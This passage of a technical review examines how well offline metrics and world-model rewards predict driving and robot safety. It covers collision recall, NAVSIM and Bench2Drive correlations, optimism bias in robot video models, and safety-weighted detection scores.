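They then divide $A$ by its overall size in each channel, the square root of the sum of its squares over all frames and positions. Writing the result as $\bar A$, the full loss is

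$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(s)\sum_k \left(1 + q_k \bar A_k\right)\left(\hat z_k - z_k\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat z$ is the model's prediction, $\lambda(s)$ depends on the amount of noise $s$, and $q_k$ is 1 if the model receives boxes for the frame and 0 otherwise. The weight $1 + q_k \bar A_k$ is never below 1, so the model still has to learn the background.

The extra weight is small. If $\bar A$ is spread evenly over $n$ cells, each gets an extra $1/\sqrt{n}$. The pedestrian in the street example, 12 pixels wide and 30 high, covers about six cells in each of the 25 frames, so $n \approx 150$ and the extra weight is about 8%. The ball-region loss from the Pong experiments, with $\lambda = 0.1$, would weight an error on this pedestrian 46 times as heavily as an error on the road.

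This suggests that the accident videos were the main reason for the model's 86% collision recall, but the study doesn't confirm it. The researchers tested a version of the model without the box-guided loss only on a different task, drawing road users at prescribed positions. The loss improved accuracy on that task, more for pedestrians than for vehicles. The researchers did not report collision recall without the loss, so we can't separate its effect on recall from that of the data.

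### Choosing between two paths

The researchers also tested whether the neutral model helps choose a safe path. For each candidate path, the world model generates a video, an object detector finds the road users in it, and a formula estimates how close they come to the car. The formula gives a higher reward for progress and comfort, but cuts the reward by at least half if a road user comes within half a metre, and by more if this happens early.

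One test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded driving to score planned paths from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. The test covered 200 scenes in which one driving policy proposed a path that scored above 0.9 and another proposed one that scored below 0.2. Choosing between the two paths with Vista gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

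Because the failing paths all scored between 0 and 0.2, these averages imply that Vista picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%. Random choice would give 50%. Even the neutral model chose a very bad path over a good one about one time in five. These paths came from planners, so they couldn't have revealed a crash the way the recorded accident paths might have.

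For the other test, the researchers drove a van at low speed while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. They ran six trials, varying the dummy's clothes, the snow on the ground, and whether the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they picked five moments before the dummy started crossing and five while it crossed. At each moment, the world model had to choose between continuing and braking, and the researchers counted the human driver's action as correct.

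Before the crossing, Vista was right at all 30 moments and the neutral model at 27. The neutral model's three mistakes all came at the last moment before the crossing, when it braked slightly too early. During the crossing, the neutral model chose to brake all 30 times, but Vista only 9 times. In one example, the neutral model gave a reward of 0.06 for continuing and 0.98 for braking, while Vista gave 0.75 and 0.59. In Vista's video of the van continuing, the dummy stayed at about the same distance, as some of the other vehicles had in the accident scenes.

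These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. Moments from the same trial are similar, so the evidence is closer to six cases than to 60. The researchers did not compare the neutral model with a simple rule such as braking for any pedestrian detected ahead, which might have done as well. The model also made its choices from recordings and never controlled the van. It needs about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of video for just one candidate path.

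### Simulated dangerous driving

Real accident videos are hard to collect, and they rarely come with exact measurements of the car's path. For the neutral model, the paths had to be estimated from the videos. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) instead generated dangerous driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. One simulated driver drove well, while the other chose its steering and speed at random, which caused it to crash and run off the road. *ReSim* added 88,000 simulator clips to 85,000 from NAVSIM and four million from online driving videos.

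ReSim followed a given path more closely when its training included the simulated clips. On recordings from Waymo, which it had not trained on, adding the clips reduced the average difference between the requested path and the one in the generated video from 1.18 to 0.86. Vista's difference was 1.89, and the real videos scored 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect. These were ordinary paths from good drivers, so Vista follows paths poorly even when nothing dangerous is happening. In some of the accident scenes, the camera car may therefore have strayed because the model controls its path poorly, rather than because it learned to predict safe outcomes.

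Yang, Chitta and colleagues also used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. A separate network, trained in the simulator, estimated a reward from each generated video. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| How the path was chosen | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
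| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two policies | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

Simulated driving accounts for 4.4 points of the 14.9-point gap between Vista and ReSim. The rest comes from other differences, such as the underlying video generator and how rewards are estimated. Averaging the two policies, which requires no world model, did better than using Vista to choose between them.

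The simulated clips helped in every comparison, but none of these tests measures collision recall, so they don't show whether ReSim would do as well as the neutral model just before a crash. In a simulator, developers can pair any situation with any action, including those that human drivers avoid. Real accident footage shows how crashes look and how people behave in them, which a simulator can only approximate.

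### Robots that succeed when they should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, gave the robot version of this problem a definition. Let $Y$ be 1 if an action would really achieve its goal and 0 if it would fail, and let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the model's video shows success. Optimism bias is then

$$\mathrm{OB} = \Pr\left(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0\right),$$

averaged over starting scenes, goals, and ways of making the action fail. The benchmark reports $1 - \mathrm{OB}$, which it calls failure preservation, so higher is better.

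The researchers suspect that a model combines a strong expectation of success, based on the starting scene, with weaker evidence from the action. Suppose successes outnumber failures by 99 to 1 in the training data, and a weak grip multiplies the odds of failure by 20. The odds are still 99 to 20 in favour of success, so the model will show success 83% of the time. That would be correct if weak grips were as rare in use as in training and failed no more than 17% of the time, but it is a serious error if the action is certain to fail.

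To test this, MiraBench changes a successful action in one of six ways. The robot may grip too weakly, let go too soon, or open its hand before its arm arrives. Its arms may also shake during contact, its wrists may tilt by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees), or its arm may overshoot the object by 30%. Models that take robot commands receive the altered numbers, while those that take text receive a description of the altered action.

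The benchmark covers 12 model configurations. The table shows nine of them, with task completion for unaltered actions.

| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, further trained on the GR-1 robot | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, further trained on the GR-1 robot | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
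| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

Kling completed every task under normal actions, and its objects kept their identity whenever they were hidden from view, but it preserved only about a third of the failures. Further training on the GR-1 robot greatly raised DreamDojo's task completion, but failure preservation fell by half in the smaller model and stayed at 12.8% in the larger one. The claim that training on successes makes optimism worse therefore rests on a single pair of models. The percentages appear to be fractions of about 39 tests per model (5 out of 39 is 12.8%), so differences of about ten points are unreliable.

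The score is also an imperfect measure of optimism bias as defined. A vision-language model compares seven late frames from the altered action's video with frames from the original action's video. If the object is in about the same place in most of them, the result counts as optimism bias. But the two videos can also match because the robot failed in both, which is likely for a model that completes only 14% or 18% of tasks. And a model whose videos vary a lot for no good reason can seem to preserve failures. The figures are most convincing for the two DreamDojo models that complete 92% of tasks, because their original videos nearly always show success. These models probably do have a strong optimism bias.

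Comparisons between command models and text models are less fair. The text often states the failure, for example that the robot lets go before reaching the crate, while a command model has to infer the failure from joint positions. The same Cosmos model preserved twice as many failures with text as with commands. Some descriptions don't imply failure at all. In the description for overshooting, the robot misses the object "before correcting its position to grasp it", and in an example for the tilted wrist, the robot moves an apple to place it in a crate. A model that follows such a text would show success, and the benchmark would count this as bias.

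The automatic judge agreed with people on 87.8% of the clear cases overall, but for Happy Horse it flagged only a third of the videos that people marked as biased, so Happy Horse's 56.4% is probably too high.

Yang, Shen and colleagues first ran a smaller study with human judges, but its reported figures conflict. For Happy Horse, the summary table gives an optimism bias of 35.7%, while the text beside it gives 62.1%. The detailed results in the appendix support 62.1%, which is the share of videos, including borderline cases, in which the altered action seemed to make too little difference. On the more direct question of whether the video still showed success, the figure was 37.9%. The conflict is worse for Wan 2.1, where the table gives 50.0% but the appendix gives 3.4% and 0% for the same two questions. The appendix figures are more useful because they come with the exact questions, but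 neither set is reliable enough to rank the models.

### Failure data and overestimated policies

As in the *WorldArena* tests, optimism bias makes a policy look better than it is. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias by training on simulated failures. They replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator with the arm slightly out of position, and kept the attempts in which the object barely left the table. These failures made up 10% of the data in the last round of training before the tests.

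They then ran three policies on four tasks, both inside the world model and on a real robot. If $x$ is a policy's real success rate on a task in per cent and $y$ its success rate in the world model, the best-fitting lines were

$$y = 0.76x + 18.41 \quad \text{without failure data}, \qquad y = 0.82x + 10.53 \quad \text{with failure data}.$$

According to these lines, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed 18% of the time without failure data and 11% with it. At a real success rate of 20%, the estimates are 34% and 27%, and at 50% they are 56% and 52%. Failure data therefore improves the estimates most for the worst policies. Above a real success rate of about 59%, the model with failure data slightly underestimates success.

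The correlation between real and predicted success rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The model already ranked the policies well without the failures, and a correlation does not change when an error raises every estimate by the same amount. A developer who looked only at the correlation would therefore have seen no reason to add the failures.

The evidence is limited to 12 combinations of policy and task, with about 17 real attempts for each. A vision-language model judged the generated videos, so some of the remaining overestimate may come from errors in its judgments. The added failures were also missed grasps, which do little harm, so they give a model no examples of a robot arm hitting a person.

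### What the data fix and what the metric reveals

Measuring collision recall revealed a fault in Vista and GEM but did not correct it. The neutral model did better because its developers changed the training data and, to a lesser extent, the loss. The realism scores were about the same, so without collision recall the developers would have had little evidence of the improvement. A team that chose its training data by realism alone could easily have left out the accidents.

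Better data sometimes improve ordinary scores as well. ReSim's simulated clips made it follow ordinary paths more closely, so a developer could have noticed their value without testing any dangerous situations. But DreamDojo's extra training greatly improved the smaller model's task completion while halving its failure preservation, so a developer who tracked only task completion would have missed the decline.

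A new metric can also reward optimistic predictions. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate generated driving videos for "behavioral safety", with lower marks for sudden collisions. This makes sense for judging whether traffic behaves normally, but it is backwards as a measure of prediction. Vista's version of the van scene, in which the van vanishes, could score higher than the neutral model's correct prediction of a crash. Collision recall avoids this by comparing each video with what happened, but it should be reported with the false collision rate, because a model that predicts crashes everywhere wouldn't be penalized on accident scenes alone.

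Training and testing on the same collection of accidents also hides some of a model's weaknesses. If MM-AU contains few collisions with cyclists at night, for example, the neutral model will have learned little about them, but missing them will barely lower its collision recall on MM-AU.

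## Which offline scores predict how safely a car drives?

Scores based on whether a planned path would hit something or leave the road predict overall driving quality better than the average distance between that path and a human driver's. It is less clear how well they predict crashes, because few studies count crashes separately.

Such scores have been studied best in driving, because offline (open-loop) scores are quick to compute and simulators can supply the outcomes to compare them with. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to compute their offline scores, but three days to test a single detector in simulated traffic.

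These studies measure errors in steering, planned paths and detected objects, not pixels, so they can't show directly whether PSNR predicts safety. But they test the same assumption, that a low average error on recordings means safe behaviour on the road.

### Similar steering errors, different driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recordings of an expert driver with the share of 25 trips the network completed when it steered the car itself.

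Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed made a brief but large mistake during a turn in the recordings, which barely affects an average over a whole recording.

Three other networks in the study show the same problem. In a town they had not trained in, each had a mean squared error of 0.0065 or 0.0066, yet they completed 1, 9 and 14 of the 25 trips. The difference between 9 and 14 could be chance, but the network that completed one trip almost certainly drove worse than the other two.

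The researchers then looked for an offline measure that tracked success more closely. The table gives the strength of each correlation, ignoring its sign.

| Error measured on forward-camera recordings | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with a wrong choice between left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |

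The last measure counts a frame as wrong if $|\hat a - a| \ge \alpha |a|$, where $a$ is the expert's steering angle, $\hat a$ is the network's and $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of 2 degrees counts when the expert's angle is 5 degrees but not when it is 30. In 12 comparisons between versions of a network, the version that scored best on this measure was the best driver 10 times, compared with 6 times for the version with the lowest squared error.

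Weighting the absolute steering error by speed did not improve the correlation, even though a steering mistake is more dangerous at high speed. Adding up the speed-weighted errors over several steps didn't help either, although a small error that is always in the same direction will eventually take a car off the road. In *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) had more success by using a model of the car's motion to turn its commands into future positions. Errors in those positions tracked driving outcomes better than errors in the commands.

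Changing the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues used recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. With three cameras, two of them facing sideways, it reached 0.77. These recordings include views a car would have after drifting off course, so they test whether the network can recover.

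The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert driver controlled the throttle and brakes. The study therefore did not test whether a low average error predicts that a car will brake for a pedestrian.

### Distance from a human driver's path

Many newer systems plan a path, a series of positions for the next few seconds. The traditional offline score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the ones a human driver reached in the recording. If the human passed a pedestrian with a metre to spare, paths one metre closer and one metre further away have the same displacement error, but the closer one hits the pedestrian.

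Low displacement error is also easy to achieve without observing the road. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, notes that about 75% of the scenes in the nuScenes dataset involve simple straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera images, matched the best published displacement errors on that dataset even though it could not detect pedestrians.

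Planners that rank higher at matching human drivers can rank lower when they control the car themselves. nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, scores planners separately on matching the human driver and on driving well. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) reports that Urban Driver, a learned planner, scored 82 out of 100 for matching the human but only 50 to 53 for driving. PDM-Closed, which tests several candidate paths in a simple simulation and picks the best, scored 42 for matching the human and 92 to 93 for driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that even a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better in nuPlan than the leading learned planners.

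### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM checks what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while the other road users moved as they did in the recording. This is still open-loop evaluation, because the other road users don't react and the car can't change its plan. The composite score for one scene is

$$S = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}.$$

The collision component $N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $D$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays on it. $P$ measures progress along the route, relative to an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. $T$ is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something at its current speed and direction. $C$ is 1 for a comfortable ride. The overall score is the average over all scenes.

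Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead. A path that hits the pedestrian scores 0, however much progress it makes. A path that achieves 60% of the possible progress, keeps a safe margin and slows down smoothly scores $(3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83$. A car that stays still can score $7/12 = 0.58$.

Multiplying by $N$ prevents progress from making up for a collision in the same scene, but averaging over scenes lets progress in other scenes make up for it. Raising progress by 5 percentage points in every scene adds about 2 points out of 100 to the score, enough to offset the points lost by hitting someone in an extra 2% of scenes.

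The *NAVSIM* paper compared this composite with nuPlan's closed-loop driving score for 151 planners. For each of the five types of planner, the composite tracked the driving score better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. This was partly to be expected because the composite is a simplified version of the closed-loop score, so a different simulator provides a more independent test.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

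*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

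| System | NAVSIM collision component | NAVSIM progress | NAVSIM composite | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
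| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The composite score ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the driving score, with a rank correlation ($\rho$) of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, but only 0.45 for the collision component.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result for collisions to a ceiling effect, since every system scored between 97.8 and 99.5. Such a narrow range makes the order of the systems less reliable, though it doesn't by itself lower a rank correlation, which depends only on that order. Six of the eight systems scored between 98.1 and 98.6, a spread of half a point, and the *NAVSIM* paper reports a spread of 0.3 points across three training runs of a single system.

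The scores span a narrow range on the component's scale of 0 to 100, but UniAD lost more than four times as many points to collisions as SafeDrive did (2.2 versus 0.5). That difference would matter to a passenger.

Leaving out one system, SafeDrive, also raises the correlation for the collision component from 0.45 to about 0.67. SafeDrive had the best collision component but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower driving score to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately and doesn't include it in the driving score.

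The driving score doesn't measure safety. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, and so does a car that drives perfectly but stops permanently halfway. The correlations with this score, low for NAVSIM's collision component and high for the composite, therefore don't show how well either predicts collisions. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation as the composite, 0.90, by multiplying the drivable-area component by progress and leaving out collisions.

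The reported rank correlation between displacement error and driving score is −0.36. The sign is as expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but the result is far from statistically significant. The figures in the paper's own table give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14. This test used a stricter version of Bench2Drive and covered seven systems, only three of them among the eight above, so the −0.36 and the 0.90 come from different sets of systems. Both figures are also very uncertain because each is based on so few systems.

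### Starting off the recorded path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), a larger study, supports the main conclusion about displacement error. It compared offline scores with nuPlan's driving score for the same 83 planners. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the driving score, while a composite similar to NAVSIM's had a correlation of 0.83.

Adding a second stage to the test raised its correlation with driving from 0.83 to 0.89. In this stage, the car starts from places it might have reached after four seconds, and a 3D reconstruction of each recorded scene supplies the camera images from these positions. The stage gives most weight to the starting positions closest to where the planner's own path ended. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

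The new starting positions also lowered scores on the collision component, which had been near the maximum. Six recent systems scored between 96.5 and 99.5 from the recorded positions, but between 79.8 and 94.5 from the new ones. This drop matters because systems have little room left to improve on the original benchmark. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a composite score of 94.6 for its best system on the original NAVSIM test, close to the 94.8 that the *NAVSIM* paper reports for human drivers.

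Cao and colleagues also checked whether their artificial images made the test unfair. They measured how well a planner trained on real images could mark roads, pavements and vehicles on a map of its surroundings.

| Images | Starting position | Map accuracy | Composite driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial | Recorded | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial | New | 36.9 | 44.2 |

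Switching to artificial images made the maps much worse but hardly changed the planned paths. Moving the car left the maps similar but made the paths much worse. An average perception score would therefore have fallen much more for the harmless change than for the harmful one. But this result comes from one planner, and others may depend more on the details that the artificial images lost.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats scores like NAVSIM's as indirect evidence of good driving. It recommends reporting them alongside at least one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

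### Object detectors and collision counts

Schreier and colleagues report the strongest link between an offline average and collisions. They trained eight designs of object detector, which find road users in laser scans, and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then ran the same planner, PlanT, with each of the 16 saved detectors on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator.

Average precision, the standard score for detectors, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects detected. Accepting less certain detections can raise recall, but it usually lowers precision. In this study, a detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 70%.

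| Offline score | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with CARLA driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision, weighted by nearness | 0.955 | Below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Planner-based, average over the path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Planner-based, end of the path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in each object's position, size, direction and speed. The planner-based scores compare the path planned from the detections with the path planned from the true objects.

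Plain average precision did very well here, although it treats a distant parked car the same as a pedestrian in front of the bumper. Unlike pixel error, it is calculated over objects rather than pixels, so a detector that misses one pedestrian among ten road users has missed a tenth of them, even if the pedestrian fills only 0.22% of the frame. Average precision already focuses on variables that matter for safety, so its success is no evidence that pixel averages would do equally well.

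Weighting objects by inverse distance makes an object at 10 metres count five times as much as one at 50 metres. This strengthened the link to collisions, probably because many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly ahead. With 16 detectors, though, the improvement from 0.903 to 0.955 could partly be luck.

The same weighting weakened the link to the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes. This also makes the collision result harder to interpret, because they counted collisions without dividing by the distance driven, and a car that gets stuck early has fewer chances to collide.

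The result for planner-based scores is surprising, since they seem the most closely related to how safely a car drives. Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on these scores alone, but they tested only one planner and two simple ways of comparing paths.

### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo found that lower training loss was associated with better driving. They used about 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. The training loss was the cross-entropy of the predicted movements, which is a likelihood loss and can therefore neglect rare hazards.

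To test driving, they adapted a series of these models to control a car in 30-second simulations, some with road users that reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures. The car followed the future closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

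As training compute $C$ increased, the number of failures $\eta$ fell roughly as

$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K,$$

where $b$ is negative and $K$ is a number of failures that more compute would not remove. Training loss and displacement error fell in a similar way. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, at least within a single design.

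This is good evidence that larger models of this kind drive better, but weaker evidence about safety. The failure count includes driving too slowly or too fast as well as collisions, and the report doesn't give a separate trend for collisions. More compute also improves many things at once, so the loss and the failure count could both fall even if the loss were a poor way to choose between two models trained with the same compute.

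In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies that also improved with more data. The policies collided less often as they trained on more scenes, though for those that imitated human drivers the gains levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict other vehicles' future positions from each policy's internal activity.

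With more data, the policies got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle often appeared too late. When the researchers corrected the internal prediction, the planned path usually became safer, so the missing information probably contributed to the danger. The collision rate can therefore fall even though a weakness remains in the most dangerous situations.

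### Why the studies disagree

The range of models in a study affects the correlation it finds. Codevilla and colleagues discarded the worse half of their networks, as ranked by each offline measure, before calculating the correlations above. If error and success have a correlation of 0.6 across all networks and both follow a bell curve, keeping only the better half lowers it to about 0.41, close to the 0.39 they found for squared error. Schreier and colleagues instead widened the range by including half-trained detectors. The 83 planners in the pseudo-simulation study included ten that only kept a constant speed or acceleration. An offline score can easily separate these ten from good planners, but a developer usually has to choose between several good ones.

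Differences in the planner matter too. All 16 detectors worked with the same planner, so differences in collisions came from the detectors. Baniodeh and colleagues compared models of one design, adjusted to drive about equally assertively. The eight systems on Bench2Drive differed in their cameras, networks, training data and caution, any of which could affect driving without a matching change in the offline score. This may be why Waymo found a close link between displacement error and driving, while comparisons across designs did not.

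The choice of situations to average over probably matters most, since changing it improved the correlation even when the models stayed the same. Codevilla and colleagues changed it by adding side cameras, and Cao and colleagues by moving the starting positions. This choice may also explain much of the success of average precision, which Schreier and colleagues calculated from what each detector saw while its own car was driving, rather than from a fixed set of recordings. The average therefore included the situations that the detector's mistakes had led to.

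*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation directly by pairing ten models that predict the paths of other road users with two planners in simulated traffic. Driving performance, which combined safety, speed and comfort, correlated strongly with prediction errors measured while the car was driving, but not with errors on a fixed dataset. How quickly the models produced predictions also mattered, because an accurate prediction is of little use if it arrives too late for the planner to act on it.

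Measuring errors while the car drives requires a simulator, which removes much of the computational advantage of an offline score. Cao and colleagues compromise by preparing the images in advance. Their method needs about 13 planning decisions per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second simulation in nuPlan.

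## What should the weights in a safety metric be based on?

Ideally, the weight on an error should reflect how much the error adds to the expected harm from the whole system. Calculating this requires a model of the controller, the surroundings and the harm from each outcome, which developers rarely have for a busy street. Simpler methods require less knowledge, but each leaves out some errors that can hurt people.

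In its simplest form, a safety-weighted metric is a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is an error, such as the squared error at a pixel or a missed pedestrian, and $w_i$ is its weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average.

| Basis for the weights | What the calculation needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image regions with named objects | The outline of every object on a list | Unlisted hazards, and rules that have no place in the image |
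| Geometry and motion | Positions, sizes and usually speeds of road users | Whether the error would change what the car does |
| Change in a planner's output | A planner to run with and without the error | Whether the changed plan is more dangerous |
| Expected harm | The controller, a model of what happens next, and a cost for each outcome | Anything left out of those models |

Researchers developed most of these methods for object detectors, not world models. A developer can apply them to a world model by running the same detector on the predicted and real frames, but the detector's mistakes then affect the score.

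### Image regions that contain named objects

The simplest method gives extra weight to the pixels of chosen objects, as the ball-region loss did in Pong and the box-guided loss did for road users. *ConsisDrive* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) used a stricter version to train a driving world model. Yang and Zhang projected the labelled box around each road user into the video and set a mask $M$ to 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the usual loss by $M$ removes the background from the loss. They warn that doing this for every training sample can damage roads and other background, so they apply the mask only to a random share of samples. A metric that measured error only inside the boxes would have the same weakness, because a model could score perfectly by predicting the pedestrians correctly even if the road was missing.

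The choice of mask can determine which model scores higher. *World Observer* (2026) masks out pedestrians and vehicles and computes PSNR on the rest of each frame, which is a sensible way to test whether a model preserves the fixed layout of a scene. But in the street example, Model A would score 33.0 decibels with this mask and Model B only 27.0, although Model A erased the pedestrian. If the mask kept only the pedestrian, Model A would score 6.0 decibels and Model B would have no error.

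In *WorldLens*, Liang and colleagues avoid masks by cropping each vehicle and pedestrian out of the generated video and rating how real each crop looks. This can expose a badly drawn pedestrian whom a score for the whole video would hide. The rating doesn't measure whether the pedestrian is in the right place, and if the crop boxes come from a detector run on the generated video, a pedestrian who has vanished isn't rated at all.

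Other metrics give different weights to different mistakes. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, tests segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. Its score treats classes that affect safety specially, including pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, and accounts for the severity of each confusion. For example, mistaking a car for a bus is less serious than mistaking it for the sky.

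The arrangement of the wrong pixels also matters. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) gives the example of a camera whose image is 1,080 pixels high and covers 10 metres of height at a distance of 50 metres. Each pixel then covers less than a centimetre, so a single wrong pixel is harmless. Five wrong pixels in a cluster are worse than five scattered ones, and worse still if the cluster lies in the car's path.

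Their method ignores errors outside a critical region of the image, along with small errors at the edges of objects, which the planner's safety margin should cover. It then slides a square window over the image and reports a danger if the share of wrong pixels in any window is too high. In one of their examples, 8 of the 25 pixels in a window (32%) are wrong, which exceeds a limit of 20%. A single window size isn't enough, because an image can have at most one wrong pixel in every two-by-two window (25%) but four in a three-by-three window (44%). This is a clear improvement on counting wrong pixels, but someone still has to choose the critical region, and it may exclude a hazard such as a child running towards the road.

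Like the ball-region loss, most of these methods give no extra weight to hazards that nobody listed, such as a ladder that has fallen off a van. Some dangers also have no pixels to weight. A speed limit still applies after the sign has left the picture, and no part of the image shows who has right of way. A mask drawn from the real frame also gives no extra weight to a pedestrian whom the model invents outside the masked area.

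### Distance, speed and the fit of a box

A mask treats a pedestrian on the far pavement much like one in front of the bumper. Metrics based on geometry and motion can distinguish the two. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2020) describes a metric that predicts where the car and every other road user will be over the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. A missed object counts as critical if it comes within a safety distance of the car during that time.

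Each critical miss gets a collision score, which depends on the likely impact speed and on whether the object is a vehicle or an unprotected person. It is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 if a death is likely. The lowest score in the frame becomes a factor $f_c$. For a detector without tracking, the safety score is

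$$S = f_c\, f_t\, \frac{A + P}{2}.$$

Here $A$ is 1 minus the ratio of misses and false detections to real objects. $P$ is the average overlap between detected and true boxes, with stricter requirements for nearby objects. The factor $f_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the delay in detecting critical objects approaches the braking time.

In one recorded street scene, with speeds increased to make a collision possible, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, giving it 100% precision and 56% recall. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed. The recall was already poor, so this is a weak example of standard scores hiding a danger. A comparison on the KITTI driving dataset is more informative. Faster R-CNN had a much higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 compared with 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score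 (0.46 compared with 0.48). Volk and colleagues infer that Faster R-CNN missed or misplaced objects that mattered for collisions. The difference in safety scores is too small to show that YOLOv3 is safer, but Faster R-CNN's large lead in precision did not carry over to safety.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replace the four collision scores with a continuous weight for each object, $W = C \times I$. The criticality $C$ describes how urgently the car needs to detect the object, and the severity $I$ describes how bad a collision would be. If the car and the object will collide in $t$ seconds at their present speeds and directions,

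$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(t - 2.5)}}.$$

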